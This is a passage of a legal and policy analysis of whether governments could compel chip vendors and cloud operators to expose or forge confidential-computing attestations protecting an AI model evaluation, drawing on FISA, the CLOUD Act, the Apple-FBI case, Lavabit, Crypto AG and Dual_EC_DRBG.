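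The old definition included any other *communication* service provider with access to communications in transit or in storage. In 2024 Congress added any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It exempted hotels and other public accommodation, dwellings, community facilities and food service establishments. The text does not mention chip makers or hardware manufacturers, so it is wrong to say that it explicitly covers them. Whether it covers them by implication depends on three premises.

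**A chip designer would have to be a service provider to be covered by the law.** Intel and AMD mainly sell products. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court relied on earlier rulings that a mobile phone does not itself provide a communication service just because its owner can use one through it, and the same reasoning would apply to a processor. But the vendors also run services. Intel distributes certificates and verifies attestations online, which makes it a service provider in the ordinary sense for those activities. The court examined each service separately, so running one covered service would not bring a company's whole business under the law. It also cited its April 2022 order, which declined to endorse making a provider give help unrelated to its work as a provider.

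**Intel would need access to the equipment.** A processor in a cloud server is equipment that may carry or store communications, but Intel normally has no login to Google's machines and no right to enter its buildings. ZwillGen's *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702* (2023), a law firm's analysis, notes that the appeals court gave "access" a technical meaning, drawing on a Supreme Court case about computer hacking. Congress later changed the requirement from access to communications to access to equipment, but kept the word "access".

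According to the press articles, this access comes through Intel's Management Engine, a small computer inside the processor or its companion chip that runs beneath the operating system. AMD has a counterpart. John Goodacre, a professor of computer architecture, told The Register that through it "any such machine anywhere can deliver any of its information". His examples show that others can misuse the feature. In one, the hacking group PLATINUM used Intel's remote-management function to send data out unseen, but the function had to be switched on and the group had to obtain the credentials, which in some cases were the factory defaults. An attack that depends on credentials doesn't show that Intel itself has a way in. Aurélien Francillon, a security researcher at the French institute EURECOM, agreed that the engine could probably serve as a backdoor but thought that network isolation would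 stop all but very advanced attackers from using it. Intel's power to sign firmware is better evidence of access, though Intel still needs someone to install the firmware on the machine.

**The government would have to be able to acquire the target's communications with the vendor's help.** Intel and AMD do not receive the evaluator's questions. Intel's online service handles certificates and attestation evidence, so a directive limited to that service would mostly yield records of which machines had requested verification and when. But Section 702 covers acquisition "with the assistance of" a provider as well as from one, so a company could fall under it without holding the communications. The vendor's most useful help would be to sign altered firmware or certify a false key, and whether the government can compel that is a separate legal question.

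Read broadly, the definition covers any company that provides some service and can access or change equipment that might carry communications. The omission of the word "communication" and the list of exemptions both support this reading. Congress would have had little need to exempt restaurants from a definition limited to communication companies. This reading would cover Intel and AMD at least for the services and updates through which they affect running servers.

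On the narrow reading, the definition covers companies that run or maintain the equipment through which other people's communications pass, such as a data centre that rents out space. "Any other service provider" comes at the end of a list of telephone, internet and cloud companies, and courts often interpret such general words in line with the items before them. The Justice Department also promised senators in an April 2024 letter that it would apply the new wording only to the type of provider in the court case, but that promise does not bind a later administration as a statute would.

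The narrow reading is more convincing for the sale of chips. The broad reading is somewhat convincing for the vendors' online services, although these give the least direct access to the questions. No public ruling has applied the 2024 wording to a chip designer. European agencies that treat the matter as settled are relying on the press articles' interpretation, which is as unwise as assuming that the FISA court would reject it.

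### Individual FISA orders

An individual FISA order does not require its recipient to be a provider, so the argument over the definition matters less than it seems. The repeal did not affect these orders, and they would replace Section 702 if Congress let it lapse permanently. Officials must show a FISA judge probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the place or facility they want to monitor. The first requirement protects a private foreigner with no links to a government. Officials would have little trouble meeting it for the European evaluator, which is part of a foreign government, because FISA lists foreign governments as foreign powers. They could meet the second by showing that the evaluator rents the enclave.

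ZwillGen points out that FISA's separate provisions for electronic surveillance and physical searches both let the court direct any "specified person" to provide the help needed, which is broader than Section 702. A judge could therefore name Intel or AMD without deciding whether either was a communication provider. However, FISA mentions carriers, landlords and custodians before "other specified person", and it requires the help to disturb as little as possible the services that the recipient provides to the target. Intel could still argue that it is unlike a landlord and provides the evaluator with no service, though this argument would be weaker if the evaluator used Intel's verification service.

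The same order would fit Google much better, because a cloud operator is a custodian of the machine and serves the evaluator. A search order could also avoid any dispute over whether data in a running computer's memory is a "communication", since it covers information and property more generally.

Officials could hardly obtain an order targeting the developer, a US company, by calling it an agent of the European government. But any method that opened the enclave to get the questions would probably expose the developer's weights as well. The developer would then depend on the court-approved rules that FISA requires, which limit how officials keep and share information about Americans, including American companies. It would probably not know that its weights had been exposed.

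Location matters more here than European debates usually assume. Individual FISA orders mainly govern collection inside the United States, and FISA defines a physical search as one on US soil. If the evaluation ran in Google's data centre in Belgium, it would be harder for officials to use a search order against the server. They could still argue that collection took place in the United States if Google's American staff extracted the data remotely, or if the evaluator's traffic passed through an American cable. A chip vendor would usually do the signing at home, but the signature would be used to open a machine abroad.

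The President, acting through the Attorney General, can also authorize surveillance without a court order for up to a year if it covers only channels that foreign powers alone use, or technical signals from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls. The example fits neither case, because a US developer takes part and the machine belongs to Google. Six days before the repeal, two Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the coming gap if necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service, their letter proposed that the order authorize surveillance. Such an order might let the agencies collect more themselves, but it would not obviously replace companies' statutory duty to help.

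### National security letters

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. The main statute requires a phone or internet company to hand over a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records if the FBI certifies that the information is relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. The FBI has also used these letters to seek records of internet activity, although Justice Department lawyers interpreted the statute more narrowly in 2008. A letter cannot demand technical help or the content of communications.

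In the running example, officials might learn from a letter to Google which foreign agency had opened the account and when, but they would not learn any of the test questions. The letter would mainly be useful as a first step, because officials who learned of the evaluation this way could then ask the FISA court for a stronger order. Intel and AMD would have a good case that the statute does not cover them, since chip designers do not carry messages for subscribers.

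The recipient can ask a federal district court to modify or cancel a letter that is unreasonable, oppressive or otherwise unlawful. It can also contest the gag, and the government then has 30 days to ask the court to uphold it.

### The CLOUD Act

European discussions of cloud sovereignty often begin with the CLOUD Act, which the House of Lords Library describes as letting the US government demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 already let investigators demand emails, files and account records from communication and cloud providers. In 2018 the CLOUD Act settled that a provider must comply for any data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

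"Possession" and "custody" are fairly plain, but "control" can cover data that somebody else stores. In civil lawsuits, some US courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the material, and others ask whether it could do so in practice. An American parent that can instruct its European subsidiary will often meet either test. If a European company runs American software on its own servers, the American supplier may meet neither test, though it is more likely to meet the practical one if it keeps remote access for maintenance.

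But the CLOUD Act is a poor fit for this example. Investigators generally obtain the content of a customer's files with a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. Testing an American model with questions about biological weapons is not in itself a crime, and wanting to learn what a foreign government knows is not grounds for a warrant. Intelligence officers would more naturally use FISA.

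The provider can ask a court to cancel or modify the demand. The Act created a special procedure for this when the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure might break foreign law, but only if the foreign country has a data-access agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. For other countries, the provider has to rely on courts' general willingness to weigh a conflict with foreign law. The evaluator may not learn of the demand until after Google has complied.

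### What an operator with encrypted memory can hand over

During one evaluation, the questions, weights and results can be both communications and stored data. The federal definition of an "electronic communication", which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court quotes, includes almost any transfer of writing, data or "intelligence of any nature" over a wire. It covers the weights and encrypted questions sent to the enclave and the score sent back. Once the files are in Google's storage, the Stored Communications Act also covers them, as data that a customer has sent to a cloud provider for storage or processing.

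The contents of the enclave's working memory are harder to classify. They come from a communication, but the machine holds them only while the evaluation runs, and some of them, such as the model's intermediate calculations, were never sent. A demand for stored data served the next day would yield nothing from that memory. To obtain its contents, officials would need a surveillance or search order in place before the evaluation began.

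If the enclave works as designed, Google holds the files and memory only in encrypted form. Computer Weekly reports that lawyers consider the CLOUD Act "encryption neutral", meaning that a company must hand over what it has but need not break its own encryption if it lacks the keys. In that case, Google could supply the encrypted files, the customer's account details, the times and addresses of connections, and the size and running time of the virtual machine. Similarly, when Signal, an encrypted messaging service, answered a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it could provide only the dates the account was created and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

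Encrypted files can still be useful to an intelligence agency, which can keep them in case it later obtains a key. Encryption stops protecting the files if Google already holds the key, as it may when a customer uses Google's own key-management service. An investigator could then argue that Google controls the readable version too, and ask for the key or the decrypted files. An evaluator is therefore safer, both legally and technically, if it keeps its keys on its own premises until its own checks pass.

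TEE.fail showed that Google could extract the keys with cheap equipment, so an aggressive investigator might argue that Google has "control" over the questions in readable form. A court that agreed would be stretching the word. Control of a document ordinarily means being able to demand it, and hardly includes a company attacking its own customer's computer to get it.

FISA directives and orders create a greater risk, because the government can use them to demand technical help. The national-security blog emptywheel suggests that the company in the 2022 case may have won because it carried encrypted communications that it could not read. This is a guess, since the government redacted the facts. If it is right, a cloud operator might once have defended itself by showing that it could not open the enclave. The 2024 wording removed that defence for any company with access to the equipment, and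 Google has that access because it owns the server. Google is probably already covered anyway as a remote computing service.

It is unclear how much help the government could then demand. Copying encrypted traffic would be routine, but attaching a probe to the server's memory or supplying malicious startup tables would require the operator to defeat a protection it had sold to its customer. Lu's *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in a Harvard law journal, argues that forcing cloud companies to give access to customers' data may be an unconstitutional search, especially if the customers used encryption and confidential computing. That argument could help the American developer, but it would do little for the evaluator. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not protect a foreigner's property abroad, and a foreign government has an even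 weaker claim.

All four powers let the government obtain information, and none expressly allows it to change a test result. They threaten the secrecy of the questions much more directly than the accuracy of the score. But if the only way to obtain the questions were to send the evaluator a forged attestation, the evaluator would have no reason to believe the score either.

### How long the secrecy lasts

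A company that receives a FISA directive or order must protect the secrecy of the operation, and there is no fixed date after which it may tell the customer. It can consult lawyers and go to the FISA court, but those proceedings are also secret. In the 2022 case, the court had to rule within 30 days and appointed no independent adviser, partly because the company had capable lawyers. The intelligence agencies published both rulings in August 2023 but blacked out the company's name and most details of its service, so its customers still cannot tell from the rulings that the case concerned them.

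The FBI can attach a gag to a national security letter by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's life. Its rules require it to review the gag after three years and again when the investigation closes. Under the Stored Communications Act, a court imposes the gag instead. In *In re Sealed Case*, Judge Garcia (2025) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that investigators can subpoena a provider's user records and separately ask a court to forbid the provider to reveal the subpoena.

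An evaluator who only suspected a secret order would have little chance of challenging it in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared surveillance, because they could not show that it was certain or imminent. Companies' transparency reports would not help much either, because US law lets a company publish the number of national security demands it has received only in broad ranges, the lowest of which starts at zero. A chip vendor that reported "0 to 99" might have received no orders or one about this particular evaluation.

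## Can a company be made to sign something false? Law and precedent

A government that wants the European evaluator's questions could make three demands. It could tell Google to hand over the data it holds, which for an enclave customer would mostly be encrypted files. It could tell Google to help it obtain more, for instance by copying the evaluator's traffic. Or it could tell Intel to certify a false key or sign altered firmware. Governments routinely make the first two demands through subpoenas and wiretaps. Forced signing is the greatest danger to an enclave, because a signature is the only evidence the evaluator has about a distant machine. US courts came closest to ruling publicly on forced signing in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to sign software that would weaken an iPhone.

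### The Apple–FBI dispute

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had one attacker's iPhone and a warrant to search it, but not the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign software that would remove this protection, and to load it onto the phone. The FBI could not do this itself, because an iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed.

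The order rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court used the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Since then, courts have considered how closely the company is connected to the case, how much the order would burden it and whether the government needs its help.

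The US government (2016) argued that Apple's signature connected it to the case, because Apple alone decided what could run on its phones and kept sending them signed updates long after selling them. Apple (2016) replied that it did not own the phone, had no existing way to reach the data and had nothing to do with the crime. A chip vendor also keeps signing firmware for products it has sold, so a judge who accepted the government's argument against Apple would probably accept it against Intel.

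The two sides also disagreed about the burden on Apple. Apple said that its engineers would need several weeks to write a new operating system, and that anyone with enough access could then adapt it to another phone of the same model within minutes. It expected many more such orders. The government said Apple had the money and skill to cope, and cited a 1980 ruling that required a telephone company to program its equipment to trace calls. Apple answered that this "programming" had consisted of a technician typing at a teletypewriter.

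The burden argument would help a chip vendor less. Intel routinely certifies keys, so certifying a false one would take very little work, although writing special firmware would take more. The vendor would have to argue that betraying its customers was itself a burden, however little work it took.

Apple's other main argument relied on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. US courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, and Apple said the order would make it "cryptographically sign" the software, "thereby endorsing code that it deems dangerous". The government answered that the order compelled conduct, with only an incidental effect on speech, and that the code had no audience.

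This argument would be stronger for a chip vendor than it was for Apple. Apple's signature would have been accurate, since the software would have come from Apple, and only a phone in the FBI's possession had to check it. A forged attestation would give a foreign government false information that it would act on. US courts often let the state require companies to disclose facts, as on warning labels, but an order to state a falsehood is much harder to defend on that basis. However, judges also give weight to national security, and they would hear the argument in secret in an intelligence case.

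### Why no appeal court settled the question

Thirteen days after the California order, a magistrate judge in New York reached the opposite conclusion in a drug case. Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, refused to make Apple unlock an iPhone 5s, even though the phone ran an older operating system that Apple could bypass without writing new software. Apple had provided this kind of help at least 70 times before it began to object.

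Orenstein held that the All Writs Act fills gaps in the law but does not let a court grant a power that Congress has considered and declined to adopt. He found that closeness, burden and necessity all weighed against the government. The government had not shown that it needed Apple's help, because it had told a court in another case that it had technology to get past an iPhone's passcode. On burden, he asked whether a court could force a drug company that objected to the death penalty to supply drugs for an execution, and the government replied only that the answer would depend on the facts. If Orenstein was right, an order to sign something false would also fail, because it would require more of a company than the help he refused to order.

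But his ruling does not bind other courts, and neither case reached an appeal court. In New York, the government appealed to a district judge on 7 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*, but dropped the case in April after someone supplied the passcode. In California, the FBI got into the phone with outside help. The government reported this on 28 March, and the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) cancelled the February order.

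Intelligence officials would be more likely to use the assistance clauses in FISA than the All Writs Act. No court has publicly ruled on whether "assistance" under those clauses can include signing something false.

### Lavabit and the demand for a key

Officials could avoid the question of forced signing by demanding the signing key and using it themselves. In 2013 the FBI demanded a private key from Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users. A court had first ordered Lavabit to help record who was communicating with the account of one user, Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA). Lavabit encrypted its users' connections, so the government then obtained a warrant for the private key that protected the whole site.

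Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, handed over the key as an 11-page printout in tiny type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. Levison gave in and closed the service, and a gag order prevented him from telling his customers why. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the penalty because Levison had not properly raised his objections in the lower court, without deciding whether the law allowed the government to demand the key.

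In a footnote to its brief against Apple, the government cited Lavabit and suggested that Apple might prefer to hand over its source code and signing key. Apple took this as an implicit threat and warned of "catastrophic security implications".

A demand for a key may be more dangerous to an enclave than an order to sign. Legally, it resembles an ordinary demand for something the company already holds, and it weakens the free-speech objection because officials would do the signing. Intel could reply that its most important keys are in secure hardware designed to prevent copying. It could also object that a key used to attest a great many machines would give officials far more than one investigation needs. Levison made a similar objection on behalf of his other users, but the trial judge was satisfied with limits on what the FBI could collect.

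### Compelled certificates

The closest published analogue to a forged attestation is a false web certificate. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, signed by a company called a certificate authority, confirming that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. *Certified Lies* (Soghoian and Stamm, 2010) describes how a government could order an authority in its own country to certify a false key, then intercept the connection and read everything while the browser showed no warning.

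A certificate authority would only have to skip its usual identity check to issue a false certificate. It could sign one for a single website, or give the government an intermediate certificate that lets officials issue as many false ones as they like. A chip vendor could presumably do the same by signing either one false attestation key or a subordinate key that lets officials certify their own.

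Soghoian and Stamm thought US agencies would rely on the assistance clauses in wiretap law and FISA, but they were unsure this would be lawful, for two reasons. The order would make the certificate authority "affirmatively lie" about who held the certificate, which raises a free-speech problem. It would also interfere with the authority's own service, which is verifying identities.

A 2003 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states gives the second objection some support. The case concerned an order that made a company use its in-car emergency system to listen to the people in a vehicle. Wiretap law requires such help to cause "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service, and the court ruled against the order because the eavesdropping disabled the emergency service altogether. FISA has similar wording, so Intel could argue that a false certificate defeats the purpose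 of attestation. The government could reply that everyone else's attestations would still work, and that the evaluator's enclave would appear to work too. Neither point is fully convincing, because the evaluator would receive none of the protection it had asked for.

The evidence that governments had used compelled certificates was indirect. At a surveillance trade fair in 2009, Soghoian found an Arizona company, Packet Forensics, marketing a small device that could intercept encrypted connections. The company told government customers in its brochure that they could load a copy of a legitimate key, "potentially by court order". A spokesman denied that the product worked as advertised, then told a journalist the next day that the technology was nothing special. The brochure shows that the company expected a market for such interception, but Soghoian and Stamm said they had no direct evidence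 of an attack.

They also built a browser add-on that warned users when a website's certificate suddenly came from an authority in a different country. The add-on could not detect an attack if the spying government used an authority in the same country as the genuine one. Their example was a Chinese executive in the United States who connects to a Chinese bank whose real certificate comes from an American company. The European evaluator is in the same position, because a genuine Intel attestation and a forged one would both lead back to the same American root.

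Only Intel can certify an Intel chip, whereas browsers in 2010 trusted well over a hundred authorities, any of which could vouch for any site. An attacker of enclaves so has fewer companies to choose from, but the evaluator cannot switch to another authority while using the same chip. Chip vendors' attestation certificates also generally lack the public logs that browser makers later added to expose false certificates.

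### Powers in Britain, Australia and China

Other states have given themselves broader and more explicit powers over technology companies than the All Writs Act provides.

| | United Kingdom | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Assistance and Access Act 2018 | National Intelligence Law 2017 |
| Who must help | Postal and telecommunications operators | Communications providers, including makers of software, equipment and components | All organisations and citizens |
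| Removing encryption or other protection | Yes, if the operator applied it | Yes, if the provider applied it, but without creating a "systemic weakness" | Not mentioned; the duty is to support, assist and cooperate |
| Who approves the most far-reaching demands | A minister and a judicial commissioner | Two ministers | The law requires no court approval |

In Britain, a technical capability notice obliges a company to stay able to help with future warrants. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a notice can require an operator to remove "electronic protection" it has applied to data, and ministers can send one to a company abroad. A cloud operator would fairly easily meet the Act's definition of an operator. A chip designer that runs no network would have better grounds to object, much as it would under Section 702 in the United States. The section does not mention false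 certificates, though its list of possible obligations is open-ended.

Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* forbids the company to disclose even the existence of a notice without the minister's permission. A notice expires after two years unless the government renews or extends it.

Apple became the main test of this power. In February 2025, newspapers reported that Britain had ordered Apple to keep the ability to read data in its iCloud storage service. Apple soon stopped offering British customers Advanced Data Protection, which keeps decryption keys on users' devices, out of Apple's reach. The Record reported at the time that if a notice was the reason, Apple would have been forbidden to say so. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes court documents indicating that the notice required Apple to remove protection where "reasonably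 practicable" and provide access to iCloud data under a warrant. Britain reportedly withdrew that notice and issued another that applied only to the UK.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected the government's attempt to keep even the existence of the case secret (Singh and Johnson, 2025). On 19 November 2026 it confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The notice's contents remain secret, and new users in Britain still cannot turn the feature on.

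Apple argues, among other things, that the Act does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers. The ruling could matter for enclaves, because a cloud operator that sells confidential computing also promises that it cannot read its customers' data. If the tribunal sides with the government, Britain could more confidently tell such an operator to keep a way to read that data.

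The dispute also shows how a company might respond without lying. Martin writes that Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing the feature in Britain, so customers there know they no longer have the protection. A chip vendor could similarly stop offering attestation to certain customers, who would lose the service but not receive a false assurance. A company might not have that choice if the notice had a narrower target.

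Australia's law covers chip makers much more clearly, because its definition of a provider includes companies that make components for communications equipment likely to be used in the country. Officials can ask a company for voluntary help, demand help it is already able to give, or order it to build a new capability. They cannot make it build a "systemic weakness", defined as one that affects a whole class of technology. But the definition excludes a weakness that the company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person, as long as other people's information stays safe.

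An order for Intel to leak its root key would almost certainly break this rule. An order for special firmware on one server might not, since it would affect only that machine, although other customers may share it. The law also lets officials ask a company to conceal a covert operation, but such concealment does not include making a false or misleading statement. A vendor could cite this as a reason not to forge an attestation, though the point is untested. Official reports on police use of the law in its first years recorded many voluntary requests but no orders to build a new capability. Those reports do not cover Australia's domestic intelligence agency.

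Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep its secrets. Chinese companies and some lawyers argue that this wording creates no power to order backdoors in products sold abroad, and other articles require the agencies to respect people's rights. Critics answer that the duty has no clear limit and that a company could hardly refuse in practice. For a foreign customer, the critics have the better argument, because the law provides no independent court where a vendor could challenge a secret request. Since 2021, separate Chinese rules have required vendors to report security flaws to a ministry within two days, which may give the state early knowledge of flaws in an enclave.

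### Whether a vendor outside the United States would be safer

The United States would find it harder to compel a non-American vendor directly, because the vendor's headquarters, engineers and signing keys would be beyond the ordinary reach of a US judge, unless it had an American subsidiary with access to the keys. This is a real improvement for an evaluator concerned only about the United States.

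How much a non-American vendor would help depends on its home country. Britain and Australia have legal powers that come closer to compelling a false signature than any the United States has openly claimed, and both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with it. A British or Australian vendor would protect a European evaluator from an American order, but not necessarily from an American request to an allied agency. A Chinese vendor would be more independent of the US government but much less independent of the Chinese government.

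A vendor in the evaluator's own country would protect the evaluator best. But the enclave also holds the American developer's weights, so the developer would have to trust a vendor that the evaluator's government could compel. Changing the vendor's nationality moves the risk from one party to the other and is unlikely to satisfy both while a single company holds the root of trust.

### Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG

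Covert cooperation between vendors and intelligence agencies is another reason to be cautious about a vendor's home country. For decades, Crypto AG sold cipher machines from neutral Switzerland to more than 100 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company, and its engineers weakened many of the machines so that the two agencies could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA remained until 2018.

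The evidence for this is unusually good. In February 2020, the *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published findings from internal CIA and German histories. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main facts later that year and found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. It is less certain how many messages the agencies read in particular crises, because the public accounts rely heavily on histories written by the agencies themselves, who had reason to celebrate the operation.

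The agencies owned Crypto AG, so they did not need a court order to compel it. Most of its employees did not know about the ownership, and its customers had chosen a Swiss supplier partly because Switzerland was neutral. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are large listed companies, and an agency could hardly buy one in secret. A more plausible modern equivalent would be an arrangement with a few people inside a company.

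Dual_EC_DRBG involved a public standard instead of a secret owner. It generated the random numbers that computers need to create encryption keys. The NSA promoted it, and the US standards agency NIST published it in 2006. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. If its internal state is *s*, it outputs most of the bits of the x-coordinate of *sQ* and takes its next state from *sP*.

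In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points *P* and *Q* might know a secret number *e* such that *P* = *eQ*. That person could recover *sQ* from one output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits, then multiply it by *e*. Since *e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*, this gives the generator's next state, and so all its later output. The attack isn't feasible without knowing *e*.

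A backdoor was provably possible, and the NSA's role in writing the standard is well documented. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Snowden described an NSA programme to influence encryption standards, including this one. NIST then advised against using the method and withdrew it in 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. Nobody has published *e* or an intercepted message that the NSA decrypted with it, so the claim that the agency kept the number remains an inference, though a strong one.

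A similar weakness could let someone predict an enclave's random numbers, work out its private key and read the evaluator's questions, even though the attestation was accurate. The weakness could also help other countries' spies. In 2015 the American company Juniper found that an intruder had altered code in its firewalls, and researchers showed that the intruder had replaced *Q* in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG with a different point.

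### China's accusation against NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and unnamed American experts who had said that tracking and remote shutdown were mature technologies. It published no technical evidence that the H20 could do either.

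NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, also denied that the chips had kill switches or spyware, and argued that adding them would help hackers and hostile states. He cited the Clipper chip, an NSA design from the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to read encrypted communications, as a mistake the industry should not repeat.

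Some Americans had proposed location and licensing controls for AI chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended that chips answer timed signals from servers so that officials could estimate how far the chips were from the servers. It also described chips that would slow down or switch off without a valid licence. But the paper presented these as features to develop, and said that no widely deployed technical solution could stop an unauthorized user from running an exported AI chip. If anything, this is evidence against the claim that NVIDIA had already installed such controls.

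NVIDIA's denial is some evidence that its chips have no backdoor. A gag order would ordinarily require silence about an order, not a detailed public denial, and a listed company that lied to customers and investors would face serious legal trouble if the truth came out. But an evaluator needs to know whether NVIDIA could sign altered firmware or certify a false key in future, and the absence of a backdoor today does not rule that out.

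### No known case of a forced forgery

No public case shows a state forcing a chip vendor or cloud operator to forge an attestation. Lavabit surrendered its website's encryption key, and Apple never wrote the software the FBI wanted. Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG involved ownership, influence and payment rather than compulsion.

An official refusal to comment reveals very little about secret orders. The Home Office refused to confirm or deny that it held information about a notice to Apple, and the ICO, Britain's information regulator, upheld that refusal in February in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). Nine months later, the tribunal confirmed that the notice existed. The public had already learned of it through leaks and because millions of customers lost access to a feature. If a forged attestation were aimed at one evaluator, other customers would see no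 change.

The absence of a known case is better evidence against widespread forgery than against a single forgery. Suppose, for illustration, that each forged attestation had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public within a few years. One forgery would stay secret 90 per cent of the time, so hearing of none would barely reduce an evaluator's suspicion that one had occurred. Ten independent forgeries would all stay secret only about 35 per cent of the time, and fifty almost never. Cloud customers have also used confidential virtual machines for only a few years, while the full story of Crypto AG took half a century to come out.

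## Export controls and the power to withdraw service

The state can also cut the European evaluator off from chips, updates, certificates or cloud service. This withdrawal is visible and requires no false signature, whereas a forged attestation works only as long as the evaluator believes it. After a withdrawal, the evaluator's questions remain secret and it has no new reason to doubt the scores it already holds, but it can no longer run tests.

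A government that can withdraw service could delay the evaluation of a model it wants on the market, or threaten a cut-off to win a concession elsewhere. Withdrawing service also has a firmer legal basis than forced signing. US officials routinely refuse export licences and impose sanctions, whereas forced signing depends on arguments that no court has publicly accepted.

Withdrawing service can still lead to a leak. An evaluator that cannot get a firmware fix must either stop testing or keep using a machine with a publicly known flaw. If it keeps using the machine, the operator or an intruder may exploit the flaw to read the test questions.

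### What an enclave needs from abroad

| Need | When it arises | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | When the owner buys or replaces machines | Existing machines keep working until they fail or become too slow |
| Firmware fixes | After each serious flaw | The machine loses its trusted status once the vendor updates its guidance |
| Certificates for attestation keys | For each new chip, and again after many firmware updates | The evaluator cannot trace the report's signature to the vendor |
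| Revocation and status lists | About once a month for Intel | The evaluator cannot tell whether the vendor still vouches for the machine |
| The vendor's verification service | At every check, for customers who rely on it | The evaluator has to run the checks itself |
| Cloud access | All the time, if the machine is rented | The evaluation stops at once |

Intel's documentation gives the clearest picture of how a machine drops out of trusted status. Intel publishes its hardware and firmware statuses in a signed list, and a machine's status can fall without any change to the machine:

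1. Intel learns of a flaw, prepares new microcode or other firmware, and announces the flaw and the fix.
2. Intel issues a new edition of the list, in which the old firmware level moves from "UpToDate" to "OutOfDate". Customers can adopt the new edition early or wait for a later date, which gives operators time to install the fix.
3. A machine that receives the fix derives a new certification key for its new level, and its owner fetches a matching certificate from Intel.
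4. A machine that does not receive the fix goes on running and signing reports. Its signatures are still valid, but the evaluator's software compares the firmware level with the list and returns "OutOfDate".
5. The evaluator decides what to do with that answer. The hardware does not shut down, and a less careful customer could ignore the warning.

An old copy of Intel's list is useful only for a while. Each edition carries a date by which Intel expects to replace it, usually 30 days after issue, and after that date Intel's verification software warns that the information is stale. An evaluator cut off from new editions would therefore notice within about a month. One cut off only from firmware fixes could continue until the next serious flaw, and the gaps between such flaws have seldom been long.

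Some of these items would be hard to withhold from a single evaluator. The lists are public and signed by Intel, so the evaluator could get them from a university in another country without losing any security. The vendors also publish much of their firmware, although some fixes reach a server only through its manufacturer. But only the vendor can issue a certificate for a new chip, and Intel can revoke the certificate of a single machine.

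The vendors differ in how much an evaluator can check offline:

- **Intel** supplies software that verifies reports on the customer's own computer, and a caching server that the customer can fill by hand and run without an internet connection.
- **AMD** lets customers download and keep each chip's certificate. It has no equivalent of Intel's status list, so the evaluator sets its own minimum firmware version. But the attestation key of an individual chip changes with its firmware, so the evaluator needs a new certificate after an update.
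- **NVIDIA** offers a verifier that runs locally but ordinarily contacts the company for reference values and for the current status of the GPU's certificate. An evaluator with saved reference values could still check the signature and the measurements, but it would not know whether NVIDIA had revoked the certificate since.
- **AWS** attestations need only Amazon's root certificate, so anyone can verify them offline. This does little against withdrawal, because the enclaves run on machines that Amazon controls.

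An evaluator that owns Intel or AMD servers and keeps local copies could probably keep working for months after a cut-off. One that rents servers from Google depends on Google every day, and if it also stores its encryption keys in Google's key-management service, it could lose access to its encrypted files.

### Two cut-offs in 2025

In February 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court, and the US government applied them to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

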